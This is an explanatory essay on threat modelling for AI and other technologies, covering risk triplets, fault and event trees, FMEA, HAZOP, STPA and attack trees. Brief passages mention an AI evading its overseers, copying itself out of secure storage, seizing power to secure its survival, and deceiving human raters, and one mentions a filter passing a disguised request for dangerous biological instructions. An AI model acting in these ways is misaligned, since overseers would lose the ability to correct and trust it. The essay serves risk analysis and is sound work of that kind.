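# Threat models: judging whether a technology risk is plausible and comparing categories of risk

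## What a threat model is and what it is for

A threat model is an explicit account of who or what could cause a given harm, by which steps and under which conditions. Security analysts write threat models for computer networks, and engineers write similar accounts for reactors and aircraft under other names. Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also use threat models, largely because the harms that worry them most have little precedent, so they cannot determine how likely those harms are from past accidents.

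The worry that hackers could shut down a hospital is too vague for anyone to say how likely it is or what the hospital should buy to prevent it. A threat model of the same worry might describe how the attack would happen. A criminal gang that wants ransom money sends hospital staff an email that appears to come from a supplier. One employee opens the attachment, and the program inside copies itself to every computer on the network that lacks the latest security update. The program then encrypts the patient records. Doctors cannot see test results, the hospital cancels operations, and some patients get worse while they wait.

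We can now check how many employees open such emails, how many machines lack the update, and whether the hospital keeps an offline copy of its records. The hospital could also stop the attack at any of these steps. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) cites a cost of £92 million for WannaCry, a cyberattack that hit the United Kingdom's National Health Service.

### The basic terms

The British product-safety regulator OPSS defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm", which covers substances, products, processes and premises. The gang's malicious program is a hazard. Harm is the resulting damage, measured in deaths, money, lost rights or another stated unit. A pathway is the chain of steps from hazard to harm. A scenario is a single pathway with a specified actor, target, means and setting, such as the gang, the hospital, the email and the out-of-date network above.

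A risk category is a group of scenarios that analysts treat together, such as cyberattacks on hospitals or, more broadly, criminal misuse of AI. The line between a scenario and a category is partly a matter of convenience, since any description leaves details open. Which scenario is chosen to represent a category matters more. *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand's lecture slides for engineers, distinguishes the worst accident that is physically possible, however unlikely, from the worst that is still believable, and from a "reference" accident that represents the likely ones. Comparing the worst case of one category with the reference case of another shows very little about which risk is larger.

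Ransom gangs attack hospitals with or without AI, so assessing AI's effect means asking how much it changes the existing risk. The baseline risk is the risk without the technology. Uplift is the increase over that baseline that the technology causes, whether in attackers' ability, the number of attempts or the damage. If AI-written emails let a gang attack fifty hospitals a year instead of five, the uplift is forty-five attacks a year.

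The same subtraction applies to accidents. Accidents happen without AI, as Bales points out, so AI makes matters worse only if it causes more accidental harm than the systems it replaces. He describes two ways this could happen. AI could take over a job because it is cheaper, even though it makes more errors than people do. Or it could make fewer errors, but with so many connected systems depending on it that one failure brings all of them down. In that case, a falling error rate would be poor evidence of safety.

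### Why a capability is not a risk

Much of the public evidence about AI risk consists of test scores, such as how well a model finds software flaws or answers questions about viruses. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that treating a high score as a high risk confuses an input with an output. The tests measure a capability, which is a source of risk, but a measure of risk has to give how likely harm is and how much there would be. Estimating these requires information that the score leaves out, including who would use the capability, against which target and by what route.

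In the hospital example, a model that writes flawless fake emails could raise the risk a great deal if clumsy emails had been holding the gang back. If staff already open the clumsy ones, and a good offline copy of the records limits the damage, the same model with the same score adds almost no risk.

Regulators have started to distinguish sources of risk from the risks themselves. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can sign, lists them separately. The list of sources includes offensive cyber capability and a model's tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive. It also includes facts about the model's surroundings: how the developer releases it, how many people use it, how easily someone can remove its guardrails, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. The list of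 risks includes large-scale cyberattack.

### Risk as a set of triplets

The definition of risk that most of this work relies on comes from nuclear engineering. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) starts by distinguishing a hazard from a risk. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it carries a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in a liner, because the ship is a safeguard. More safeguards reduce the risk but never eliminate it.

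They then break the question "what is the risk?" into three. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? One answer to all three is a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of them:

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. A risk is thus a list of the things that could go wrong, each with its likelihood and its damage. In a footnote, they define a hazard as the same list without the probabilities, {⟨sᵢ, xᵢ⟩}. A frightening account of what some technology could do describes only a hazard if it leaves out the probabilities.

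Some invented figures for a single hospital over one year show how the list works.

| Scenario | Probability | Damage | Probability of at least this much damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware reaches a few office computers | 0.20 | £100,000 | 0.242 |
| Attackers lock patient records for a week | 0.04 | £5 million | 0.042 |
| The whole network fails for a month | 0.002 | £100 million | 0.002 |

The last column is a running total of the probabilities, starting from the bottom row, which works only if the scenarios do not overlap. Kaplan and Garrick call the plot of this total against damage the risk curve.

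Kaplan and Garrick prefer to describe risk as "probability and consequence" because they think the common phrase "probability times consequence" is misleading. The table shows why. Multiplying probability by consequence gives £200,000 a year for both the second and third rows, but a hospital might absorb a £5 million loss every twenty-five years or so, while a £100 million loss might close it. Adding the products of all three rows gives an expected loss of £420,000 a year, which is useful for a budget but hides the loss that could close the hospital. Damage can also be measured in more than one quantity, such as deaths and money, though this makes the curve more complicated.

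For an event that has never happened, pᵢ cannot be an observed frequency. Kaplan and Garrick treat it as a degree of confidence and use frequencies only to define the scale. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000.

One objection is that nobody can list every scenario. Critics raised it against the Reactor Safety Study, a large American study of nuclear accidents published in 1975. They worried more about the scenarios nobody had thought of than about those on the list. Kaplan and Garrick reply that the list for every alternative to building reactors is also incomplete, so incompleteness alone does not favour one choice over another. They also add a category, number N + 1, for "other" scenarios, and ask what probability it deserves.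 There is always at least one piece of evidence for estimating this, which is that nothing in that category has happened yet.

I expect this evidence to be quite useful for a machine that has been in operation for decades and much less useful for a new one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) adds that engineers' methods assume people can name in advance most of the ways a system can fail, and that this assumption does not hold for general-purpose AI in open-ended use. For such AI, the "other" row may therefore be the largest on the list.

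### Threats, hazards and adversaries

Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, joked that half the problems in the world come from people using the same words with different meanings. "Threat" is one such word. In *Threat Term Used Properly in Government Report* (2006), a security practitioner defines a threat as a party with both the capability and the intention to exploit a weakness in something of value. Under this definition, an intruder who breaks into a web server is a threat, and the software flaw they exploit is a vulnerability. A hazard in the engineering sense involves no intent, and the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) definitions in *Appendix E Glossary* trace an accidental hazard to negligence, error or unintended failure. But the US emergency agency FEMA uses a definition of "threat" that also includes natural occurrences, so a reader cannot tell from the word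 alone whether anyone intends harm.

Intent changes the analysis because people who want to cause harm adapt to defences, whereas a flood does not. If the hospital trains its staff to spot fake emails, a gang may buy a stolen password instead. The probability of an attack by one route therefore depends on the defences along all the others, and an analyst who lowers the estimate for email has to consider which routes attackers will use instead. DHS (2010) added "adaptive risk", "non-adaptive risk" and "threat shifting" to its official vocabulary.

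Touzet and colleagues use "threat modeling" only for the branch of risk modelling that usually involves an adversary. The European Commission avoids the phrase because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity, and uses "risk modelling" for any structured attempt to specify the pathways to a harm. Writers on catastrophic AI risk use "threat model" more broadly, for accidents and gradual social damage as well as attacks.

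Advanced AI also makes the distinction harder to draw. A system that evades its overseers to pursue some goal might adapt to each new safeguard, much as a burglar would, even though no human intended the harm. The Commission's definition of insider threats already includes hostile operations by AI models, such as a model copying itself out of secure storage.

### A development model and a risk model

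With a hospital, the analyst can inspect the network. With future AI, the system at the centre of the story does not exist yet, and the threat model has to supply it. Rohin Shah, who had recently joined the AI company DeepMind, proposed a definition in a talk of February 2021 that takes this into account. According to Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a threat model combines a development model, which describes how people come to build a powerful AI system, with a risk model, which describes how that system leads to existential catastrophe. (An existential catastrophe is human extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential.)

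Shah gives an example of each half without the other. The first is an old story about a machine that maximises some quantity, and that seizes power and resources and secures its own survival as means to that end. This is a risk model without a development model. It suggests remedies, such as building machines that do not maximise or that learn their goal from human behaviour, but it gives no way to judge whether anyone will build such a machine. The second is the prediction that powerful AI will come from large neural networks trained on language or by trial and error. Shah found this plausible, but it is only a development model. It does not describe what could go wrong, so it does not suggest what to fix.

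Shah's own candidate joins the two. Developers train neural networks on many different tasks, and the networks acquire general skills. Then the world changes, for instance because of a pandemic. The system adapts competently and keeps its large influence, but it no longer does what people want. Several lines of work follow from this: inspecting networks to see which concepts they have learned, searching for situations in which they misbehave, and having them fall back on a safe policy in unfamiliar conditions. Shah insisted that both halves describe the same system, and said that the field did not yet have compelling examples of either model.

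### Arguing for the future or assuming it

A development model is a claim about the future, and Bales describes two ways to handle such claims in a threat model. One is to assess how plausible they are. The other is to assume them, in which case the threat model is conditional and describes the danger if the future unfolds as specified.

Bales takes the second course. He assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world in the coming decades, that change stays slow enough for people to keep up with it, at least with the help of AI tools, and that nobody builds AI agents with limitless, insatiable goals. He also assumes that AI becomes much more capable and spreads through the economy. He asks whether, in that world, disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and other harms could aggravate one another until they add up to a catastrophe. These assumptions suit his purpose because they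 exclude much of what stories of a sudden AI takeover depend on, so a reader who finds those stories far-fetched still has to address his scenario.

Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI takes the other approach. According to *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey by DeepMind's safety researchers, Carlsmith splits the argument into six claims, starting with the claim that the relevant kind of AI will become feasible, and gives each a probability. Together they yield about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, which he would raise by a couple of percentage points to allow for scenarios the six claims don't cover. Many threat models fall between the two approaches. For example, Ajeya Cotra's assumes that AI companies race ahead, that a particular training method keeps working at larger scale, and that safety efforts stay basic. She then argues for the first and third assumptions.

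The difference is easy to state in symbols. Let A stand for the assumptions and C for the catastrophe. Then

P(C) = P(C | A) × P(A) + P(C | not A) × P(not A)

A conditional threat model addresses only P(C | A), the probability of catastrophe given the assumptions. Suppose a reader accepts a figure of 10% for that and thinks the assumptions are 40% likely to hold. The scenario then contributes 4 percentage points to the total risk, and the model does not cover the 60% chance that the assumptions are false. Quoting the 10% without the condition is therefore misleading. The advantage of a conditional model is that its author does not have to estimate how likely the assumptions are, which may be little better than a guess. The DeepMind reviewers observe that Carlsmith does not go into much detail on the 65% he gives his first claim.

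### The decisions it serves

The least demanding use of a threat model is to decide whether a risk deserves attention. Bales compares his aim to that of NASA engineers, who look for failures plausible enough to investigate or guard against, without trying to prove that a mission will fail. A conditional model is often enough for this purpose, provided that its assumptions are plausible and its steps hold up when analysts test them.

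Kaplan and Garrick observe that people cannot avoid risk and can only choose between risks. Ranking risks requires estimates of their probability and damage as well as scenarios. Such estimates are scarce for catastrophic AI risk. Jackson and colleagues find that scenarios have become more sophisticated, but most of the work is still qualitative and so is hard to use for setting priorities. They also find that experts have not agreed on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is.

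The third decision, and the one Shah had in mind, is where to direct research. The test in the announcement of his talk, *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup* (2021), is how much less likely a piece of research makes the story. Applying it requires detail about mechanisms, which a model built for estimating probabilities may lack. The DeepMind reviewers praise Carlsmith's six claims for helping to estimate probabilities and locate disagreements, but complain that, without a development model, his report makes it hard to come up with concrete research questions.

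## Writing out the steps from a technology to harm

Nobody can write out every way a technology might do damage, so the analyst first chooses scenarios and then breaks each one into steps. Engineers have several methods for this, most of them developed for reactors, aircraft and chemical plants. Each method tends to miss accidents that another would find.

### Choosing which scenarios to write out

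One approach is to list every combination of possibilities and then rule most of them out. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, does this with scenarios defined by their actor, target and "vector", or type of attack. For cyberattacks, the actors come from a five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states, the targets from government lists of critical sectors such as finance and health care, and the vectors from a study of real incidents. Combining the lists gives 560 scenarios, the number that five kinds of attacker, sixteen sectors and seven kinds of attack would produce.

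They then narrow down the combinations, favouring those that have been common in the past and dropping unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites. They also check that the remaining scenarios cover the different ways AI could help attackers: improving each attack, increasing the number of attacks, or allowing attacks that nobody could carry out before.

The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), presents nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Four of them form two pairs, one about gangs extorting companies and the other about sabotage of facilities. Within each pair, the same kind of attacker targets a small victim in one scenario and a large one in the other. Comparing the two shows whether AI helps an attacker take on bigger and better-defended victims.

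In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues concede that a grid like this favours historically common scenarios and could miss, for example, an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a new kind of self-spreading program. They think the bias is tolerable because they look only twelve months ahead. The cyber study adds another bias by keeping only scenarios in which AI was expected to help attackers noticeably. Its models indicate that current AI raises the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. This result doesn't estimate how many kinds of cyberattack AI makes worse, because the study had already excluded the kinds where nobody expected AI to help.

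The grid also has no place for accidents, because every cell involves an attacker. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the AI system instead. Probabilistic risk assessment is the nuclear and aerospace practice of working out accident sequences and their likelihood. The paper sorts the features of a system and its surroundings under four headings: its capabilities; its domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology; its affordances, meaning the inputs, connections and permissions that let it act; and the parts of society or nature it could affect. Each heading branches into narrower ones, down to individual hazards.

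In bottleneck analysis, the main search technique, the assessor imagines one feature at the highest level plausible for the system, holds everything else fixed, and looks for harms that become possible. For an AI assistant that drafts a hospital's letters to patients, more medical knowledge might change little as long as a clerk reads every letter, but permission to change appointments would let an ordinary mistake cancel an operation. Assessors also look for pairs of features that are worse together than apart. They consider harm from competence, when a system succeeds at something people do not want, as well as harm from incompetence.

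Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Murray and colleagues object that this approach produces a potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios. The objection seems fair, particularly since the hazards in the framework are only illustrations and assessors have to add their own. Two careful teams could produce quite different lists for the same system.

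Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, starts from six risks that people already discuss: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Chin describes each along seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What it records |
|---|---|
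| Intent | Whether someone means to cause the harm |
| Competency | Whether the AI does harm by succeeding or by failing |
| Entity | Whether people, AI systems or both are acting |
| Polarity | Whether one agent causes the harm or several do by interacting |
| Linearity | Whether causes form a simple chain or feed back on one another |
| Reach | Whether the harm extends to people outside the activity |
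| Order | Whether the harm is direct or follows from an earlier effect |

Chin then draws a flowchart of one example scenario for each risk and marks where people could intervene. For environmental damage, the hazard is data centres' electricity use, which is unrelated to what an AI model can do.

The dimensions are less useful for telling scenarios apart. Weapons and cyberattack get the same description except for who is acting, although their steps have little in common. Some labels are also debatable. Chin classes the harm from weapons as mostly confined to those directly involved, even though a disease can spread to strangers. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective and that each flowchart covers only one of many possible scenarios. The dimensions probably work best as a check on a finished list. For instance, if every scenario on the list involves a deliberate attack, the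 analyst has left something out.

### Fault trees

A fault tree works backward from an unwanted event, which engineers call the top event, to the combinations of causes that would produce it. Take a storage tank at a chemical plant. An operator fills it, watches a gauge and closes a valve when the tank is full. If the gauge fails, an alarm should warn the operator in time. The tank overflows if the gauge fails and the operator misses the alarm, or if the valve sticks open. With invented probabilities for a single filling, the tree looks like this:

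- **Tank overflows** (either of these is enough)
  - **Operator does not know the tank is full** (needs both of these)
    - Gauge fails: 0.1
    - Operator misses the alarm: 0.2
  - **Valve sticks open:** 0.01

Engineers call the two kinds of junction OR gates and AND gates. If the causes are independent, the probabilities combine as follows:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

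The operator is therefore unaware with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the tank overflows with probability

1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.01) = 0.0298, or 2.98%.

Simply adding 2% and 1% would give 3%, because it counts twice the rare fillings in which both things go wrong.

A cut set is any combination of failures that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one of those failures would prevent the event. The tank has two minimal cut sets, {gauge fails, operator misses the alarm} and {valve sticks open}. A broken gauge and a stuck valve together also cause an overflow, but that set is not minimal because the stuck valve alone is enough. Touzet and colleagues explain that analysts use minimal cut sets to decide which failures to quantify and fix first.

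Halving the number of missed alarms would bring the risk of an overflow down to 1.99%, and might take only a louder bell. A valve that never stuck would bring the risk down to 2%. A manager who saw only the cut sets might still choose to replace the valve, because it can cause an overflow alone.

This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, which is often false. If the gauge and the alarm share a power supply, for example, the operator might miss the alarm 60% of the time when the gauge fails. The overall rates of gauge failure and missed alarms could still be 10% and 20%, but the probability of both happening would be 6%. The risk of an overflow would more than double, to 6.94%, even though the three figures in the tree stayed the same.

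Fault trees are harder to draw for AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, but Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a modern AI model doesn't divide into parts like this. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other industries, Koessler and Schuett suspect that fault trees and event trees alone are too simple for catastrophic AI risk, which also involves economic, political and social factors that affect one another. An analyst can avoid part of the problem by treating the model as a single component and drawing branches for the people and systems around it. For example, Touzet and colleagues sketch a tree for an AI disinformation campaign that destabilises an election, with branches that include human overseers who fail to spot the fakes and platforms that spread them.

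### Event trees

An event tree works forward from a starting event and splits wherever something can succeed or fail. For the tank, the starting event is the operator beginning to fill it.

| Does the valve work? | Does the gauge work? | Does the operator notice the alarm? | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | Overflow | 0.0100 |
| Yes | Yes | – | No overflow | 0.8910 |
| Yes | No | Yes | No overflow | 0.0792 |
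| Yes | No | No | Overflow | 0.0198 |

The two overflow rows add up to 0.0298, the same as in the fault tree. The event tree also shows the near misses, in which the gauge fails but the alarm prevents an overflow. These are four times as common as overflows from the same cause, so a plant that records them can learn about its gauge without waiting for a spill.

The event tree can also continue past the overflow. The wall around the tank may hold the liquid or leak, and the vapour may or may not catch fire. Each branch ends in a different amount of damage, whereas a fault tree has one top event. Analysts therefore often use both, with an event tree to set out the sequence and a fault tree for each safeguard to show how it could fail. A bow-tie diagram combines the two, with causes to the left of a central event, consequences to the right, and barriers marked on each side.

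### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, was the first attempt to do this for whole nuclear power plants. A team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed two American reactors. They began with events such as a broken cooling pipe. They used event trees to follow what would happen as each safety system worked or failed, and fault trees to estimate how often the systems would fail. They concluded that reactors posed a very small risk to the public, and their summary compared the danger from a hundred reactors with the danger from meteorites.

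The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The reviewers could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. They also found the calculations hard to follow and thought the study's summary described it badly. They responded to the complaint that the trees left accidents out by saying that no tree can be complete, and that an analyst should instead show that the omissions add little to the risk. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

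Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water because a relief valve opened, as it should have, and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators thought this meant the valve was shut, but it meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. Other instruments seemed to show that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, which was working, and about half of the core melted.

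The study partly covered the accident, although the accident is often cited as a case of an omitted sequence. It had found that small leaks were a larger danger than the huge pipe breaks that worried regulators at the time, and the stuck valve amounted to a small leak. But the two reactors it analysed were of different designs from the one that melted. Its trees also mostly represented operators as people who might fail to do something, and largely left out a crucial step in this accident, in which operators switched off a working safety system because their instruments had misled them.

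The accident improved the method's reputation more than the study had. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry began to use probabilistic risk assessment after Three Mile Island. The NRC published its own manual, the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), in line with the Lewis group's advice to use the method more widely. At NASA, an early calculation had given missions an unacceptably low probability of success, which discouraged the agency from making more such calculations until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the meantime, it relied on methods that did not produce a probability, chiefly failure mode and effects analysis.

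### Failure mode and effects analysis, and HAZOP

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each part of a system can fail, the cause of each failure and its effect on the rest of the system. The fault tree for the tank has a single entry for "gauge fails". In an FMEA, the analyst would distinguish a gauge that reads too high, which makes the operator stop early and does no harm, from one that freezes at its last reading, which can cause a spill. In an extended version, the analyst also scores each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect, then ranks the failures by their combined scores.

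Touzet and colleagues apply this to a common way of training AI models, in which people rate the model's answers. One possible failure is that the model learns to trick the raters and later takes harmful actions to pursue its own goals. This failure gets a very bad score for detection because successful deception is by definition hard to see.

The main weakness of FMEA is that it considers failures one at a time. For the tank, an analyst would write in the gauge's entry that the alarm still warns the operator, and in the alarm's entry that the operator can still read the gauge. Both entries are correct, but neither shows that two-thirds of the risk comes from the gauge and alarm failing together.

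Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to find departures from normal running that nobody had thought of. A team goes through the plant's drawings pipe by pipe. At each point, they combine a quantity, such as flow or temperature, with a guide word, such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse", and discuss what could cause that departure and what it would do. "Reverse flow" might lead someone to realise that when the supply pump stops, the contents of the tank can run back and contaminate the supply. The team would not find this problem from a list of parts, since pumps are supposed to stop from time to time.

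HAZOP examines deviations from normal operation, so it needs a clear account of what normal operation is. A pipe has an intended flow, but it is much less obvious what "more" or "reverse" would mean for a chatbot that millions of people use for different purposes. Koessler and Schuett cite one adaptation of HAZOP to AI, from 2015, but HAZOP is not among the ten techniques they review in detail.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

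System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst draws the system as a set of loops, each with a controller (a person, program or organisation) that gives commands and receives feedback. For each command, the analyst works out when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon. At Three Mile Island, the operators gave a dangerous command when they cut back the cooling, and the pumps responded correctly to it.

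Suppose the plant adds a program that tops up the tank every morning at six. At five to six, an operator sees that the tank is low and opens a second inlet by hand. The alarm sounds when the tank is nearly full, and the operator closes the inlet. But the program keeps pumping until it has delivered its full batch, and the tank overflows. The gauge, the alarm and the valve all worked, the program did what its designers specified, and the operator followed the rules, but the designers had never settled whether the program or the operator was in charge of the level.

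Many worries about AI have this form. Touzet and colleagues apply STPA to a company that releases an AI model. An automatic filter checks the model's answers, and staff can overrule the filter. The filter approves a disguised request for dangerous biological instructions, and the staff overrule it too late. An analyst who studied only the filter would try to improve it, but drawing the whole loop might lead them to ask first how quickly the staff see what the filter has approved.

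STPA does not produce probabilities, so an analyst who needs one has to put its findings into a tree or another numerical model.

### Attack trees

The methods so far deal mainly with accidents. An attack tree, which the security expert Bruce Schneier described in 1999, resembles a fault tree, but its top event is an attacker's goal and its branches are ways to reach it. Attackers choose among the branches, so the calculations differ from those for a fault tree.

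Suppose a gang can get into a hospital's network with a fake email, which works 30% of the time, or with a stolen password, which works 20% of the time. If the gang can try both and the attempts are independent, it gets in 44% of the time. If a failed attempt would alert the hospital, the gang has only one try, so it picks the email and gets in 30% of the time. If the hospital then trains its staff until fake emails work only 10% of the time, the gang switches to passwords, and its chance of getting in falls only to 20%. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues use an OR gate when attackers can try every branch and a separate CHOICE gate when they can try only one.

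They divide an attack into broad stages, such as getting in, moving through the network and causing the damage, taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Each stage either succeeds or fails, and the attacker has to succeed at all of them. They acknowledge that this ignores partial success and steps that help an attacker but aren't essential. They chose stages over full attack trees because a tree has to be built for a particular network, and no single network can represent all the companies in a sector. Data on particular networks are also scarce, and experts would have to estimate an impractical number of probabilities.

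The table gives a problem at the tank that each method would be good at finding and one that it would probably miss.

| Method | Would probably find | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | The gauge and the alarm failing on the same night | An accident other than the chosen top event, such as a pump that burns out because the tank is empty |
| Event tree | A small spill that becomes a fire | An overflow that starts some other way, such as rain entering through an open hatch |
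| FMEA | A gauge that freezes at its last reading | Two failures that are harmless except together |
| HAZOP | Liquid that runs backward into the supply | Confusion between shifts about who is filling the tank |
| STPA | A program and an operator who both fill the tank | A rare failure that matters only because it is more frequent than people think |
| Attack tree | An intruder who fakes the gauge reading and mutes the alarm | Any accident that nobody intends |

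A skilled team would catch some of the problems in the last column anyway, but Koessler and Schuett still advise AI companies to use several techniques. A second technique probably adds the most for the effort if it starts from a different point than the first. A team with a fault tree would learn more from an afternoon of STPA than from adding detail to the tree.

### How finely to divide the steps

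Whatever the method, the analyst has to decide how much detail to include. Vesely and colleagues split this into two decisions, using a telephone as the example. The external boundary determines whether the system is just the telephone or also includes the line in the street and the national network. The limit of resolution determines how far to take the system apart, whether into earpiece and cord or down to individual screws. If the bell is too quiet, the analyst can draw the boundary close to the telephone, but static on the line calls for a wider one. Vesely and colleagues advise analysts who want to calculate a probability to stop at parts for which failure data exist.

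Such data seldom exist for AI, so experts have to supply the estimates. Smaller steps are easier to think about, and a test of a narrow AI capability may match one small step when it could not match the whole attack. Small steps also show where a safeguard would do the most good.

But splitting a step into smaller ones can leave out some of the ways an attack could succeed. Suppose an expert thinks that a gang has a 30% chance of getting into a hospital's network. An analyst splits this into three steps. The gang writes a convincing email (80%), an employee opens the attachment (50%), and the program runs without being detected (50%). The product is 20%. The ten-point difference might come from stolen passwords and other ways in, which the expert considered but the three steps leave out. Murray and colleagues raise this problem in the methodology paper. They also warn that experts who estimate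 small steps separately may each imagine a different attack, so the combined figure may not describe any attack that could happen.

Their rules of thumb follow from this. They split a step until an expert can estimate it and the different ways AI could help are visible. They leave out steps that an attack can succeed without, and steps whose cause of failure has already been counted. They keep a step whole when there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how attackers carry it out. The cyber study keeps state attackers' steps broad because their methods are often unknown. It also doesn't divide a step that nearly always succeeds, since the detail would hardly change the result.

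The right amount of detail also depends on the model's purpose. A hospital deciding what to buy needs the separate steps for email, because each suggests a different purchase. Someone comparing cyberattacks with biological attacks may do better with a few broad stages for each, such as the design, production and release in Chin's biological flowchart.

### What the list leaves out

Some pathways will be missing however the analyst divides the steps. Statisticians can allow for this by adding a "leak" to an OR gate, which is the probability that the event happens for a reason not in the model. If the tank has a 1% chance of overflowing for some unlisted reason, the total becomes

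1 − (1 − 0.0298) × (1 − 0.01) = 0.0395,

or 3.95% instead of 2.98%. The leak does the same job as the "other" row that Kaplan and Garrick add to their list of scenarios, and it is just as hard to estimate. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the leak matters but set it to zero to keep their first models simple.

If the leak is set to zero, the total over the listed scenarios is a lower bound on the risk, provided that the estimates for those scenarios are right and the scenarios don't overlap. But if experts overestimate every step, the total can be too high even when half of the scenarios are missing. A model of nine cyberattacks gives only a lower bound on the risk from cyberattacks in general, so estimating the whole risk requires working out what share of it the nine represent.

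The Lewis group's answer was to show that the omissions are small. An analyst can check a storage tank's tree by counting how many of the recorded accidents at similar tanks it would have included. AI systems keep changing, so an analyst would learn little about next year's accidents from a similar check.

Comparisons between risks can also mislead when some lists of scenarios are less complete than others. Security analysts can draw on long catalogues of real attacks, while people who study a gradual loss of human control have almost no past cases. If the security analysts list nine scenarios and the other group lists two, the nine may well add up to a higher total risk. That could mean that cyberattacks are the greater danger, or only that analysts have had more practice describing them.

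## Deciding whether a risk is plausible

A list of scenarios can be too long as well as too short. Analysts can always imagine more, and they will never finish if they draw a fault tree for each one. They have to decide which scenarios are worth analyzing before they estimate anything.

### Possible, plausible and probable

A scenario is possible if nothing known to be true contradicts it. For example, hackers could conceivably shut down every hospital in a country on the same night. The scenario becomes plausible once someone identifies a pathway that known facts do not rule out. A gang might break into a company that supplies software to most of the hospitals and hide malicious code in a routine update. Calling the scenario probable is a claim about its likelihood, which the pathway alone does not support. The attack could be plausible and still have only a one in ten thousand chance of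 happening this year.

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, distinguishes physical possibility (anything the laws of nature allow) from technical possibility (only what people can build). People arguing about future technology often show that something is physically possible and then assume that it is technically possible too.

Calling a risk plausible mainly means deciding to look into it further, and Bales claims only that his scenario is plausible in this sense. OpenAI looks for an identifiable causal pathway when it decides which risks to track.

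### When a bare possibility is enough

Many arguments about new technology rest only on what is possible. Hansson (2005), a philosopher, calls them mere possibility arguments in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, a paper about nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. Opponents argue that nobody should develop a technology because it can lead to some terrible outcome, and enthusiasts argue that people should develop it because it can lead to a wonderful one. Critics of nanotechnology feared implants that control people's minds, while some of its admirers hoped it would revive frozen corpses.

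Some of these arguments are good. In Hansson's example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it might be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should still put it down, since he loses nothing by doing so. Tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ might prove toxic after years of use. Stopping research on them because of that possibility would be much less reasonable, since they might also cure people whom existing drugs cannot.

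But people can invent such possibilities without limit. Almost any action or failure to act might start a quarrel that ends in a war. Hansson therefore proposes two tests.

The test of alternative effects involves looking for an opposite outcome of the same technology that is at least as plausible and important. Insect-sized flying robots could carry out attacks, but they could also gather intelligence, which might make war less likely. Hansson leaves this example unresolved. A critic could reply that terrorists would use the robots too, and a defender could reply that the robots would help find the terrorists.

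The test of alternative causes is whether the outcome is just as plausible without the technology. The "nano divide" that critics warned of, between people with and without access to nanotechnology, is a poor argument against nanotechnology in particular. Sanitation, medicine and computers already divide rich countries from poor ones, and any useful invention could do the same. Hansson treats the promise of cheap desalination in the same way, because some other technology might just as easily provide it.

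These tests eliminate many bad arguments, but they depend heavily on the meaning of "no less plausible". Hansson allows one outcome to cancel another when nobody can tell which is more plausible. That is reasonable if nobody could find out, but not if a week's work would settle it. Once an analyst has identified a pathway to the harm and nobody has identified one to the benefit, the two are no longer equally plausible.

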